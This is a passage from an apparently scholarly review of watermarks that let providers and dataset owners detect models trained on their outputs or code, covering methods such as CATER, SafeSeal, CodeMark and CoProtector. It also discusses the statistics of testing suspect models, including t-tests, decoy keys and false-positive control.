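To test a suspect model, the provider counts a word as a hit only if it is the forced word for its context. Xuanli He and colleagues estimated the hit ratio of an innocent model from the provider's own training text, instead of assuming, as before, that all synonyms are equally common. This is more realistic, though another company's model may use synonyms in different proportions.

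The table gives the reported p-values for students trained entirely on marked answers. In the first three rows, teacher and student were both ordinary Transformers, the standard design for language models. In the next three, the teacher was a pretrained model, mBART for translation and BART for summaries. The last row repeats the second row's test after an attempt to clean the marked answers.

| Mark and student | Translation | Summaries |
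|---|---|---|
| Earlier synonym mark | < 10⁻¹⁰ | < 10⁻⁸ |
| CATER, part of speech | < 10⁻⁷ | < 10⁻⁷ |
| CATER, grammatical role | < 10⁻⁴ | < 10⁻² |
| CATER, student of the same pretrained design | < 10⁻⁴ | < 10⁻⁵ |
| CATER, Transformer student | < 10⁻⁵ | < 10⁻³ |
| CATER, convolutional student (an older design) | < 10⁻⁵ | < 10⁻³ |
| CATER, part of speech, after ONION | < 10⁻⁵ | < 10⁻⁷ |

The conditional mark is therefore weaker than the earlier one, but students of different designs still learn it. It was also detectable when the imitator sent sentences on other subjects, with p-values below 10⁻⁵ for IWSLT14 and below 10⁻⁶ for legal documents. Quality hardly changed, as marked students scored at most 0.3 BLEU below unmarked ones.

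None of the six results for students of pretrained teachers reaches the p-value of 10⁻⁶ that He and colleagues recommend to judges. Their unmarked students also came closer to being falsely accused than one would like. Most had p-values above 0.1, but the paper reports only p > 0.01 for some translation students.

ONION is a filter that uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to remove words that look out of place. For translation, it weakened the evidence but lowered the student's score from 30.8 to 27.0 BLEU. For summaries, it left the reported p-value unchanged and lowered ROUGE-L from 31.2 to 25.9. No imitator would want to lose that much quality, but ONION was a poor choice of attack because its designers meant it to catch the strange trigger words that attackers plant in training data, and the watermark uses ordinary words such as "region".

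In translation, the versions that in theory concealed the watermark best also gave the provider the weakest evidence. The p-value was below 10⁻⁷ with first-order contexts, 10⁻⁶ with second-order and only 10⁻³ with third-order, probably because the student must learn a separate preference for each context and sees fewer examples of each as the number of contexts grows.

The same problem appears when an imitator mixes marked answers with human text. CATER worked only when more than half of the training data was marked, whereas He and colleagues had detected their earlier mark at around 10%. Human writers use both synonyms in every context, so training on their text brings the student's word choices closer to normal. If human writers use "area" and "region" equally often after pronouns, marking 10% of the training set raises the share of "area" in that position from 50% to only 55%, and marking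 half raises it to 75%. An imitator who trained on equal amounts of text from three providers would probably escape all three providers' tests, because each mark would cover only a third of the data.

Zhao and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, found CATER less reliable even when nobody tried to remove the watermark. It scored between 76 and 83 on their ranking test, while the older synonym method scored 100 on all three tasks. Some unrelated models must therefore have had higher hit ratios than some real students, which is hard to reconcile with p-values below 10⁻⁷. The mark may vary a lot between training runs, which would not be visible from a single p-value, or Zhao and colleagues may have implemented the method differently.

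### Substitutions that fit the sentence

CATER hides the frequencies but doesn't check whether a substitute preserves the meaning. Among the published examples, "the lack of information" becomes "the lack of data", and "we share responsibility" becomes "we share obligation". A provider can't detect from part-of-speech tags that the second phrase sounds wrong. *Safeguarding text generation API's intellectual property through meaning-preserving lexical watermarks* proposes choosing a substitute only after identifying the word's sense in the sentence.

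Yang and colleagues' random-bit method uses substitutes that a language model suggests. They used it to mark the abstract of their own paper, *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (2023). They wanted to recognise the text itself rather than a model trained on it.

Pang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *ModelShield*, let the provider's model choose its own marked words. The provider adds an instruction to each query telling the model to include some special words in its answer, and records the words it chose. Because the model picks the words as it writes, they should fit the sentence, and there is no fixed list for an imitator to discover. But the provider again has to store something for every query, which synonym rules had made unnecessary. Pang and colleagues reply that providers already keep their customers' conversations.

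They also object that CATER requires the protected model's conditional probabilities. That seems to be a misunderstanding, since He and colleagues calculated the frequencies from a large body of training text and didn't need access to the model's internals.

The most elaborate version so far is SafeSeal, which Dang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection*, describe. It alters a finished answer in four steps:

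1. A program finds names, dates, numbers and similar details and leaves them alone. The remaining nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs are candidates for replacement.
2. A small language model reads about 200 tokens around each candidate and suggests substitutes. Filters remove opposites, wrong parts of speech and bad fits such as "an fruit".
3. A second model compares the sentence before and after each substitution. Only substitutes with a similarity of at least 0.92 remain, and the program skips any word with fewer than two.
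4. A secret key and the surrounding words determine which substitute wins.

The filters would have caught "a outstanding deal", but they miss other mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, students who "are suing the college" become students who "are contacting the institution", which changes the meaning. Dang and colleagues nevertheless present this example as a success, with a similarity score of 0.968. In their survey, human judges preferred SafeSeal to six other methods, choosing it in 56 of 120 comparisons, against 24 for the runner-up. The extra processing added 3.4 seconds to answers that normally took 4.7 seconds.

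Dang and colleagues then trained students on 20,000 marked summaries. Their detector flagged 72.8% of the texts from a student of LLaMA-2 and 61.9% from a student of Mistral, both openly available models. The figures for the random-bit method were 5.4% and 1.0%. The older synonym mark appeared to disappear, with hit ratios of 0.16 and 0.11.

The comparison with the synonym mark is doubtful. Under that rule, the provider writes the marked word at every opportunity, so its own answers should have a hit ratio close to 1. Dang and colleagues measured 0.33 for LLaMA-2 and 0.28 for Mistral before any student was involved, which suggests that they didn't reproduce the original method faithfully.

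SafeSeal's own result is also hard to interpret, because the reported results include no student trained on unmarked answers from the same teacher. Its detector is a classifier trained on 40,000 examples to separate marked from unmarked text, and it labels each text without giving a p-value. It wrongly flagged about 7% of unmarked text from Mistral, so a rate of 62% or 73% is striking. But without such a student for comparison, it is impossible to know how many of those texts the classifier flagged because of the watermark and how many because the student had picked up its teacher's general style.

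## Testing a suspect model: the binomial test and Student's t-test

A provider can use the binomial test when it knows in advance how often an innocent model would write the marked form. The rate may follow from the design of the mark. If a random key marks one of two forms at every choice, for example, an innocent model should hit about half of them. Often, though, the provider can find the rate only by questioning other models. It then has two averages to compare, and the usual tool is Student's t-test, which shows whether the gap between them is larger than chance variation would explain. ("Student" was the pen name of the statistician William Gosset, who published the test in 1908. It has nothing to do with student models.)

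A t-test compares the average scores of two sets of answers, where each answer's score may be its hit ratio. The provider can collect one set from the suspect model and the other from a reference model that was never trained on watermarked answers. Both sets can also come from the suspect model under different conditions. For example, *DuCodeMark* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares a code model's outputs with and without a pattern that should trigger the watermark.

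### Calculating t

Let x̄₁ be the suspect's average score, s₁ the standard deviation of its scores (how widely they vary from answer to answer) and n₁ the number of answers. The same letters with a 2 describe the reference model. The two-sample formula is:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

The top of the fraction is the gap between the averages. The bottom is its standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary from one batch of answers to the next. The provider converts t into a p-value with the t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails for smaller samples. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here n₁ + n₂ − 2.

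Suppose the provider collects 50 answers from each model. The average hit ratio is 0.62 for the suspect and 0.48 for the reference, and both standard deviations are 0.20. The standard error is 0.20 × √(2/50) = 0.04, so t = 0.14/0.04 = 3.5 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.0007. With only 10 answers from each model, the standard error rises to 0.089, t falls to 1.57, and the p-value is about 0.135, so chance could easily explain the same gap.

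This formula assumes that both models' scores vary equally. Welch's version drops that assumption:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The degrees of freedom are then (a + b)² / (a²/(n₁ − 1) + b²/(n₂ − 1)), where a = s₁²/n₁ and b = s₂²/n₂. The choice of formula matters most when the provider has few answers from the more variable model. For example, it might have 10 answers from a suspect with a standard deviation of 0.30 and 100 from a reference model with a standard deviation of 0.10. For a gap of 0.14, the standard formula gives a p-value of about 0.0015, while Welch's gives 0.18. The standard formula pools the two variances, so the many less variable answers from the reference model make it underestimate the uncertainty about the suspect.

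If both models answer the same prompts, the provider can subtract one score from the other for each prompt and test the differences:

t = d̄ / (s_d/√n)

Here d̄ is the average difference, s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of prompts. The test has n − 1 degrees of freedom. This paired version helps when some prompts lead to more marked words than others, because the subtraction cancels that variation. In the example with 10 answers, a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' scores would reduce s_d to 0.126, which would raise t back to 3.5 and lower the p-value to about 0.007.

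Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, found that pairing greatly lowered the p-values in a related problem. Their method, STAMP, lets the owner of a dataset check whether a model trained on it. A language model rewrites each document several times with different watermark keys, and the owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. A model that trained on the published version should predict it better than the private ones. For four sets of test questions, the p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.14 without pairing. With pairing, all four were below 0.001, and the smallest was 6.6 × 10⁻⁶.

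### When an innocent model prefers the marked word

The original binomial test by He and colleagues assumes that an innocent model uses all the words in a synonym set equally often. Suppose each set contains two words and the key happens to mark the more common word in most sets, so an innocent model writes the marked word 60% of the time. With 60 marked words in 100 places, the p-value is 0.057, which would probably not lead to an accusation. With 600 in 1,000, it is below one in a billion. Collecting more text makes a false accusation more likely, because the model does prefer the marked words, but not because it was trained on watermarked text.

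A reference model removes the assumed rate, but a significant t-test then shows only that two models differ. Models from different companies probably use many synonyms in different proportions, and a t-test will pick this up if it has enough answers. The provider therefore needs many unrelated reference models, and it has to treat each model, not each answer, as one observation. If k reference models have hit ratios with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula for a suspect with hit ratio x is:

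t = (x − m) / (s × √(1 + 1/k))

If ten reference models have a mean hit ratio of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.06 between models, a suspect model at 0.62 has a t of 2.2 with nine degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.05. The same gap gave a p-value of 0.0007 in the comparison with a single reference model, because that calculation did not account for how much models not trained on the watermarked output differ from one another.

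The reference models also have to answer the same kind of prompt as the suspect, because a threshold set on one kind of text can fail on another. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of watermarked text, including the version of Google's SynthID detector that they believe is in use. They used 10,000 ordinary web passages to set that detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. The threshold worked on other passages from the same collection, but on Python code the detector flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples on average.

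Models released before the provider began watermarking its answers are the safest references, since they can't have learned the watermark from text on the web. But their age can be a problem because language changes. Dao and colleagues found that thresholds set on one year's web text became less reliable for later years with several watermarks, and that SynthID's detector was affected most.

### Repeated words

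The binomial formula treats every place with a choice as an independent coin toss. Suppose an innocent model's answers contain 40 such places, but these involve only five words, each appearing eight times, and the model always makes the same choice for a given word. If its choices match the key for four of the five words, it scores 32 hits out of 40, and the binomial formula gives the chance of at least that many as 9 in 100,000.

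In fact, the only randomness is in whether the key picked the model's preferred form for each of the five words. This gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of agreement. All five words agree in one pattern and exactly four agree in five others, so the real chance of at least four agreeing is 6 in 32, or about 19%.

A t-test on whole answers handles a word that recurs within one answer better, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the same habit can show up in all 50 answers.

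In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues measured how much repetition raises the false-positive rate. They studied watermarks in which a key and the preceding tokens determine which next tokens count as marked. Earlier researchers had checked false positives on only about 500 unmarked texts. Fernandez's team tested 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten keys, for a million checks of each version of a watermark.

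The z-test, which most researchers used at the time, approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve. In trials, it produced far more false positives than the chosen thresholds allowed. One ordinary text about a genus of insects had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because it repeated the same tokens many times.

Part of the error came from using the normal curve, which approximates the probability of rare events in short texts poorly. If a quarter of tokens count as marked and a 20-token text contains 15 of them, the normal curve gives a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, while the exact binomial p-value is about 30 times as large, at 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. Exact tests narrowed the gap between theoretical and actual error rates, but the researchers also had to count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once per text to close it. The rates then matched, except that false positives remained slightly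 too common for a watermark that ignored the preceding tokens.

Even this isn't enough for very long texts, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025). Any fixed key favours certain sequences of tokens, and some of these will be common in ordinary language. The share of marked tokens in unmarked text might then be 0.505 instead of 0.5. At that share, the binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.0008 for 100,000 tokens and about 10⁻²³ for a million.

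### Decoy keys

A provider that doesn't trust the formula can replace it with decoy keys. It draws a large number of extra keys in the same random way as the real one, never uses them to mark anything, and scores the suspect's answers with each. An innocent model has had no contact with any of the keys, so the real one is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If b of the B decoys score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is:

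p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If none of 999 decoys scores as high as the real key, the p-value is 0.001. The provider doesn't have to assume anything about word frequencies or independence, because the model's habits affect the decoys' scores in the same way as the real key's. In the example with five words, about 19% of the decoys would score as high as the real key, so its score would no longer count as evidence.

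*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) uses this idea to protect datasets. The owner draws 250 word pairs at random from the dataset's common words and edits the text so that the words in each pair appear together more often. The owner then checks whether these pairs stand out in 20,000 outputs from the suspect model. Any other set of 250 pairs could serve as a decoy, and a counting formula gives the result for all possible decoys at once. In trials of 1,000 random keys on two unmarked models, the false positive rate stayed close to the chosen level and was generally below it.

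They also drew 1,000 random sets of keys for STAMP's paired t-test and applied it to models that hadn't trained on the data. At a threshold of 5%, the test gave false alarms up to 15.8% of the time. It assumes that such a model predicts the published and private versions equally well on average. This is roughly true across all possible keys, but with any one set of keys the published version may be easier to predict. Adding documents with the same keys doesn't help, because they share the same bias.

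Rastogi and colleagues had found no false positives when they checked six datasets on an untouched model. But a test with a false alarm rate of 15.8% would show no false positives in six independent checks about 36% of the time, so six datasets were too few to reveal the problem reliably.

Decoy keys also take much less work than reference models, because the provider can score the same answers again. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, checked their tests by varying the key on one model they had fine-tuned on unmarked text, to avoid training many models. Such a check can show that the formula gives the right error rate for random keys, but the provider still needs reference models to see how other innocent models score with the key it actually uses. Random decoys also aren't a fair comparison for a rule such as CATER's, which comes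 from an optimisation program rather than a random draw.

### One key for every suspect

A decoy test limits the false positive rate averaged over all the keys the provider might have drawn, but the provider draws one key and uses it against every suspect. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag unmarked text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider who draws one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%. Innocent models share many common phrases, so a bad key could implicate several of them.

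Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several text watermarks with an advertised false positive rate of 1%. On the kind of text where each watermark performed worst, between 4.5% and 17.1% of keys, depending on the watermark, had an actual rate above 1.5%.

One precaution is to test the key before using it. In a 2025 paper, Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 candidate keys on 100 unmarked texts for each version of their watermarks, and kept the key whose p-values were most evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be for unmarked text. They then checked the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

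Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold. A provider that accepts an error rate of α should flag a text only when the p-value is at most α²/4. For an error rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000. Suppose the false positive rate at this threshold, averaged over all keys, is at most α²/4. Then at most a share α/2 of the keys can have a false positive rate above α/2, since a larger share would push the average over the limit. The chance of drawing one of these bad keys is therefore at most α/2, and the chance of a false alarm with any other key is also at most α/2, so the total chance of error is at most α.

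In the experiments, the stricter threshold eliminated every key with a rate above 1.5%. It usually reduced detection of marked 1,000-token passages only slightly, for example from 99.8% to 99.3% for one common watermark, though for another detection fell from 99.4% to 89.4%. Detection fell more for shorter passages. The guarantee covers only tests whose p-values are correct on average for any kind of text, so it does not cover tests with thresholds set on reference text.

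### Testing more than once

A provider that has changed its mark several times may want to test for all the old ones. If it tests an innocent model for 30 unrelated marks at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 30 × 0.05/30 = 5%, even if the tests overlap. The Šidák correction, 1 − 0.95^(1/30), is exact for independent tests and gives almost the same threshold. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) applies the Šidák correction to a provider that marks each answer with a key picked at random from a set. Giving each customer a separate key also means more tests. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that if a detector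 tries every key and keeps the best score, the upper bound on its false positive rate rises with the number of keys.

A provider also raises the chance of a false positive if it tries several sets of prompts, or keeps collecting answers until the p-value falls below the threshold, and reports only the final result. To prevent this, it should fix the key, the prompts, the number of answers and the threshold before it queries the suspect model. It could deposit them with a third party to prove that it did so.

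### A threshold for the courts

He et al. recommended that judges use a threshold of 10⁻⁶ because the gap between marked and unmarked models was small, and they worried that providers might use CATER to sue innocent services. By the Bonferroni rule, this threshold would keep the total false alarm risk to 5% across 50,000 tests, which is enough tests for almost any honest search through marks and suspect models.

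However, a strict threshold doesn't prevent false positives if the formula for the p-value is wrong. The p-value for the innocent model with 600 marked words in 1,000 places would fall well below 10⁻⁶, as did the one for the Wikipedia text about insects. Fernandez and colleagues examined a watermark that generates several versions of a passage and keeps the one with the most marked tokens. When they tested an innocent model's continuations of such passages, the p-value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. The model tended to predict the same words as the generator for ordinary reasons, and the selection had ensured that many of those words were marked.

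It is hard to get a p-value near 10⁻⁶ from a test that avoids the formula. A provider that ranks a suspect among k reference models can't obtain a p-value below 1/(k + 1), so it would need 999,999 reference models to reach 10⁻⁶. Testing a million decoy keys is practical, but the keys must be distinct. D synonym sets of two words each allow only 2ᴰ possible keys, so reaching 10⁻⁶ takes at least 20 different sets, and with only 20, the suspect would have to agree with the key on all of them. A p-value of 0.001 from decoy keys can still be better evidence than one of 10⁻⁹ from a formula whose assumptions nobody has checked.

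### Success rates and the size of the bias

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Dataset Watermarking* that people need statistical training to understand the p-value from a t-test. They prefer a success rate, which they apply to models that describe program code in words. In the watermarks they study, a trigger in the code should make the model write a particular word. A check succeeds if the word appears in the model's description only after the trigger is added to the code. Judges would understand a 90% success rate more easily than a p-value of 10⁻³⁰, and the percentage also shows how strong the effect is.

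But a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a model that ignores the trigger would succeed. Zhang and colleagues adapted an older watermark, CodeMark, and one version succeeded in 17.0% of checks in Python. The word also appeared in 38.6% of the descriptions of plain code. A model that ignored the trigger and wrote the word at random in 38.6% of all descriptions would succeed in 0.614 × 0.386 = 23.7% of checks, so the 17.0% is no evidence that the model responded to the trigger.

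The p-value is easy to misread. Chen and colleagues take a p-value of 0.05 or less to mean 95% confidence that a model trained on the marked data. Suppose a provider tests 200 models, of which 10 are students, and the test detects all 10. At the 0.05 level, it will also flag an average of 9.5 of the 190 others, so nearly half of the accusations will be false.

A small bias can still give a small p-value if there is enough text. With 10,000 answers from each model and the same standard deviation of 0.20, a gap of just 0.01 gives a t of 3.5, the same as a gap of 0.14 with 50 answers. The provider should therefore report the gap with a 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of it. For the gap of 0.14, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.22 with 50 answers. With 10 answers it runs from −0.05 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with no gap.

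In He and colleagues' main experiments with synonyms, the hit ratios of marked and unmarked students differed by about 0.3 or more. A gap of 0.01 is far smaller. It could come from training on a few marked answers mixed into a large amount of human text, or from ordinary differences in vocabulary. Only a good set of reference models would help the provider tell which.

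## Interchangeable forms in program code, from 2022

Two pieces of program code can do exactly the same thing, whereas words such as "great" and "outstanding" always differ slightly in meaning. In Python, `print(x)` and `print(x, flush=False)` do the same job, because `flush` is an optional setting that stays off unless the programmer turns it on. A provider can swap one for the other without changing what a customer's program does.

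Code is harder to mark than prose because one wrong symbol can stop a program from running, while a reader can overlook an odd adjective. Often the grammar of the language and the purpose of the program leave only one sensible next symbol. Lee, Hong and colleagues found in *Who Wrote this Code?* that marks designed for ordinary text work poorly on code because of this low entropy. Spacing and line breaks leave more freedom, but programmers routinely run formatters, which impose a standard layout. Variable names survive a formatter, but a single command can change them throughout a project.

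### Shifting the balance between equivalent forms

That leaves expressions that a programmer can write in more than one way. *CodeMark* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) counts such expressions in 412,178 Python functions from public projects. The table converts three of those counts to rates.

| Usual form | Equivalent form | Places per 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|
| `x = []` | `x = list()` | 217 |
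| `print(x)` | `print(x, flush=False)` | 33 |
| `range(x)` | `range(0, x)` | 32 |

To mark an answer, the provider runs it through a parser, which breaks the code into its grammatical parts. A second program finds the places where either form would work and rewrites some or all of them. Suppose a model creates 15% of its empty lists with `list()` and the rest with `[]`. If the provider rewrites every `[]`, the share of `list()` rises to 100%. If it rewrites 41% of them at random, the share rises to 50%, which makes the mark weaker but less noticeable.

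At the rates in the table, a provider would have to read about 1,250 functions to find 40 uses of `range`. It can save effort by giving the suspect model code that stops just before `range` would appear and asking it to continue.

Supposedly equivalent forms also need checking. CodeMark's experiments used `print(x, flush=True)` as the alternative to `print(x)`. It prints the same text but sends it out immediately, which can slow down a program that prints a lot. *CodeGenGuard* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists `isinstance(x, int)` and `type(x) == int` as interchangeable. Both check whether x is a whole number, but if x is `True`, the first returns `True` and the second returns `False`.

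### Marks for training datasets

Researchers introduced the t-test to code watermarking to protect training datasets rather than a model's answers. In these methods, the owner of a code collection alters some of the code before releasing the collection. If a developer later trains a model on it, the owner can test the model for the alterations.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2021) developed *CoProtector* in response to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose developers had trained it on public code regardless of the licences. The tool, which they presented at a conference in 2022, adds altered functions to a project, along with a public notice that data collectors should skip the project. In one version, the altered functions contain the names "poisoning" and "protection", and their descriptive comments contain the word "watermelon".

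A model trained on these functions learns to associate the three words, so one can serve as the trigger and another as the target. For a model that completes code, "poisoning" is the trigger and "protection" is the target. For a model that writes code from a description, the owner puts "watermelon" in the description and checks the output for either of the other two words.

To test a suspected model, the owner sends it the same inputs with and without the trigger. Each output scores 1 if the target appears and 0 if it doesn't, and a t-test compares the two averages. Sun and colleagues tried this on three models, one each for writing, searching and describing code. With about 400 altered functions added to a training set of 394,471, the test detected the mark within 500 queries, and in many experiments it needed only 10.

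Adding far more altered functions sometimes made detection worse. When there were at least half as many altered functions as originals, the code-writing model started to produce the target even without the trigger. The test measures the difference the trigger makes, so it performed badly even though the model had clearly learned the mark.

Anyone who searches the files for "watermelon" can find CoProtector's mark. CodeMark, from an overlapping team, replaces the strange words with pairs of equivalent forms, an idea taken from the synonym marks of He and colleagues. In one mark, the trigger is `x = list()` and the target is `range(0, x)`. Wherever a function creates an empty list and later uses `range`, CodeMark rewrites both in these rarer forms. A model trained on this code should write `range(0, x)` more often after `list()` than after `[]`.

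The owner can test for the watermark without a reference model. A model that wasn't trained on the watermarked code may still write `range(0, x)` often, but it should do so about as often after `[]` as after `list()`. The owner therefore makes two versions of each prompt, one with `[]` and one with `list()`, and uses a t-test to compare how often the target model continues with `range(0, x)`.

Sun and colleagues tested four such pairs, two in Python and two in Java, on small models based on GPT-2 and CodeT5. Each mark affected 0.4% to 2.7% of the functions in the training data. The p-values ranged from 5.2 × 10⁻²¹⁵ to 0.0021 for marked models and from 0.27 to 1 for unmarked models. Average losses in quality were below 1%.

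Two features of the experiment favoured the test. The prompts came from the marked training data, so a model could pass by reproducing functions it had memorised. The unmarked models were also small. A stronger model that matches the style of its prompt could link `list()` to `range(0, x)` without having seen the marked data, because a programmer who writes `list()` probably likes explicit code and may be more inclined to write `range(0, x)` too. Sun and colleagues advise owners to avoid pairs that naturally occur together, but an owner can check for such pairs only in its own dataset.

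The marks were hard for people to spot. In the first round of a study, 22 programmers who knew nothing about watermarks called 15.6% of CodeMark's samples suspicious, against 27.6% of unmarked code and 43.9% of CoProtector's samples. After they learned how both methods work, the figures were 15.6%, 10.9% and 70.7%, respectively. The study used only ten samples from each method, and each participant judged only ten snippets, so the difference between CodeMark and unmarked code could easily be chance.

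Marking less of the code made the marks harder to detect. When Sun and colleagues marked only 20% of the eligible code, the t-test still detected the mark at the 0.05 level in six of the eight combinations of mark and model. At 10%, it detected the mark in four, three of them with GPT-2. The researchers recommend embedding several pairs in case some fail, although each extra pair requires another test.

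They also suggest that a provider could use CodeMark to protect a model against copying, since any model trained on a marked dataset carries the mark. Yang and colleagues tested this by training two teacher models on data containing CodeMark's pairs, then training student models on the teachers' responses. The test did not detect the mark in any of the eight students at the 0.01 level. An imitator's queries are mostly ordinary code that seldom contains a pair's trigger, so the teacher's responses give the student little chance to learn the pairing.

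### The first mark for code-generation services

In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Large Language Model-Based Code Generation APIs via Watermarks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed the first mark to protect code-generation services from imitation training. They replace tokens in the service's answers with "synonyms" from the programming language, and the mark is the resulting change in how often each form appears. They devised six schemes, each based on a different kind of synonym, and turned them into more than 30 rewriting programs. To check whether a suspect service is a copy, the provider queries it remotely and runs statistical tests on its output.

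Li and colleagues tested the method on code generators they had fine-tuned from CodeT5 and CodeBERT, two publicly available models. They report that the marks didn't disrupt normal users, added negligible overhead and were hard to notice. They also report that attackers who knew all six schemes could hardly remove the marks without badly damaging the stolen model's accuracy.

In ToSyn, a method by Yang and colleagues, the model writes its code as usual and the service then applies a secret, fixed set of rewrites to every answer. Unlike CodeMark, ToSyn needs no trigger, so the marked forms appear throughout a student model's training data. Without a trigger, however, it is again difficult to determine how often a model that wasn't trained on those answers would use the same forms.

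A retest by Yang and colleagues gives some idea of these rates. They gave two open models, CodeGen and DeepSeek-Coder, 100 pieces of code that stopped just before a choice between interchangeable forms. The table shows how often the marked form appeared before and after the service's rewrites, and the p-values for students trained on the marked service's output. The first figure in each cell is for CodeGen and the second for DeepSeek-Coder.

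| Marked form | Unmarked answers | Marked answers | p-value for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print(x, flush=False)` | 0; 0 | 84; 93 | 2.1 × 10⁻²¹; 1.9 × 10⁻³² |
| `range(0, x)` | 5; 3 | 91; 93 | 5.4 × 10⁻³³; 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| `x = list()` | 14; 14 | 95; 91 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹²; 1.8 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| `x = dict()` | 17; 18 | 98; 97 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵; 1.4 × 10⁻²⁹ |

The unmarked rates run from 0 to 18%, so a binomial test that assumed 50% would be badly wrong. The rates are similar for the two models, which is encouraging, but two models are too few to show how much rates vary among models not trained on the marked code. A form that unmarked models never write, such as `flush=False`, gives the clearest evidence but is also the easiest for an imitator to notice.

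All eight students passed easily, but Yang and colleagues didn't use ordinary imitation training. Their students copied the teacher's output probabilities, which a commercial service need not reveal. Rewriting finished code doesn't change those probabilities, so the experiment must have treated this mark specially. The p-values may therefore poorly predict the results for a student that learns only from the text of the answers.

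When Yang and colleagues trained the students further on 100,000 human-written functions, the mark soon faded below the level that the test could detect. The students had learned only to always use the marked form, and training on human code brought their choices back to normal. An imitator could easily do the same, since the public collection these functions came from contains more than 400,000 in Python alone.

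Yang and colleagues' own mark, CodeGenGuard, withstood this treatment. It is meant for models whose weights are public, and the marked form appears only after a secret string of eight tokens. But their test failed in every case when they trained a student on the text of the teacher's answers, as a customer of a commercial service would have to. Answers to ordinary queries rarely contain such a mark. A provider that sells answers therefore needs something closer to the method of Li and colleagues, which marks the code every customer receives.

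The wording of the test prompts also affects the result. A prompt that ends in `x =` can be completed as naturally with a number or a string as with an empty list. With such prompts, one student of a CodeGenGuard model wrote `list()` 20 times in 100 with the trigger and 15 times without it (p = 0.36). When Yang and colleagues put the comment "initialize an empty list" above the gap, the counts became 51 and 16 (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹³).

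### Changing the forms back

The claim that informed attackers can hardly remove the marks deserves some doubt. Yang and colleagues attacked CodeGenGuard using a method they say follows the evaluation by Li and colleagues. They used Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns, to find and delete expressions that might belong to a mark. This hid five of the eight marks, but the share of programming problems that the models solved fell by 2.6 percentage points for CodeGen and 14.9 for DeepSeek-Coder.

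An imitator can remove the watermark without deleting parts of a program, which would break it. It can change `range(0, x)` back to `range(x)` wherever it appears, and every program will still work because the two forms do the same thing. Some Python style checkers can already make this change automatically. The imitator doesn't need to know which forms the provider chose, because it can go through a list of common equivalents and change each one in the code to its usual form.

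A longer list of pairs would make this more laborious. Yang and colleagues found over 1,000 optional settings in NumPy, a popular Python library for calculations, that a provider could spell out or omit, but only 34 of them had a frequency above 0.1% in their collection of Python code. They point out that an attacker could list and reverse all the frequent forms. CodeGenGuard addresses the shortage of frequent forms by inserting code that never runs, where rare forms can appear. A dataset owner might accept that, but customers would probably object to useless lines in their programs.

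### Marks in names and first letters

Names offer many more choices than optional settings do. Chen and colleagues' DuCodeMark, another mark for datasets, uses the way programmers join words in a name. C programmers usually write `total_count`, while Java programmers write `totalCount`. DuCodeMark switches to the less common style in selected functions and adds two line breaks to a message each one prints. A second version adds the data type to the name, as in `output_str` for text.

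For code completion, the naming style is the trigger and the extra line breaks are the target. Chen and colleagues tested three code models with just over a billion weights, using 500 samples for each independent-samples t-test. The p-values for marked models ranged from 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹⁵. Unmarked models either had p-values of at least 0.32 or never produced the target.

The mark barely affected the models' scores on programming problems, but it changes what some programs print. Two line breaks at the end of a message can leave a blank line on the screen, which could cause trouble if another program has to read the output.

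DuCodeMark is also designed to make a model perform worse if someone removes the marked functions from its training data. Chen and colleagues alter some other functions so that they always return −1.0 instead of the correct answer. A model mostly doesn't learn these errors while the marked functions are present, but it does once they are removed. In one test, which covered only seven functions of the affected type, the success rate fell from 32.15% to 3.57%. This defence is of little use for a model's answers, because a company could hardly sell code with deliberate errors.

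Fahad, Fuad and Sakib (2026), in *PromptMark*, put the mark in the first letters of names and comments. Their method needs no access to the inside of the model, so a company can use it even if it rents the model from someone else:

1. The company counts the first letters of names in human-written Python and keeps the 10 to 12 most common.
2. A secret key picks the marked letters from this group.
3. Written instructions tell the model to start names and comments with marked letters where it can.
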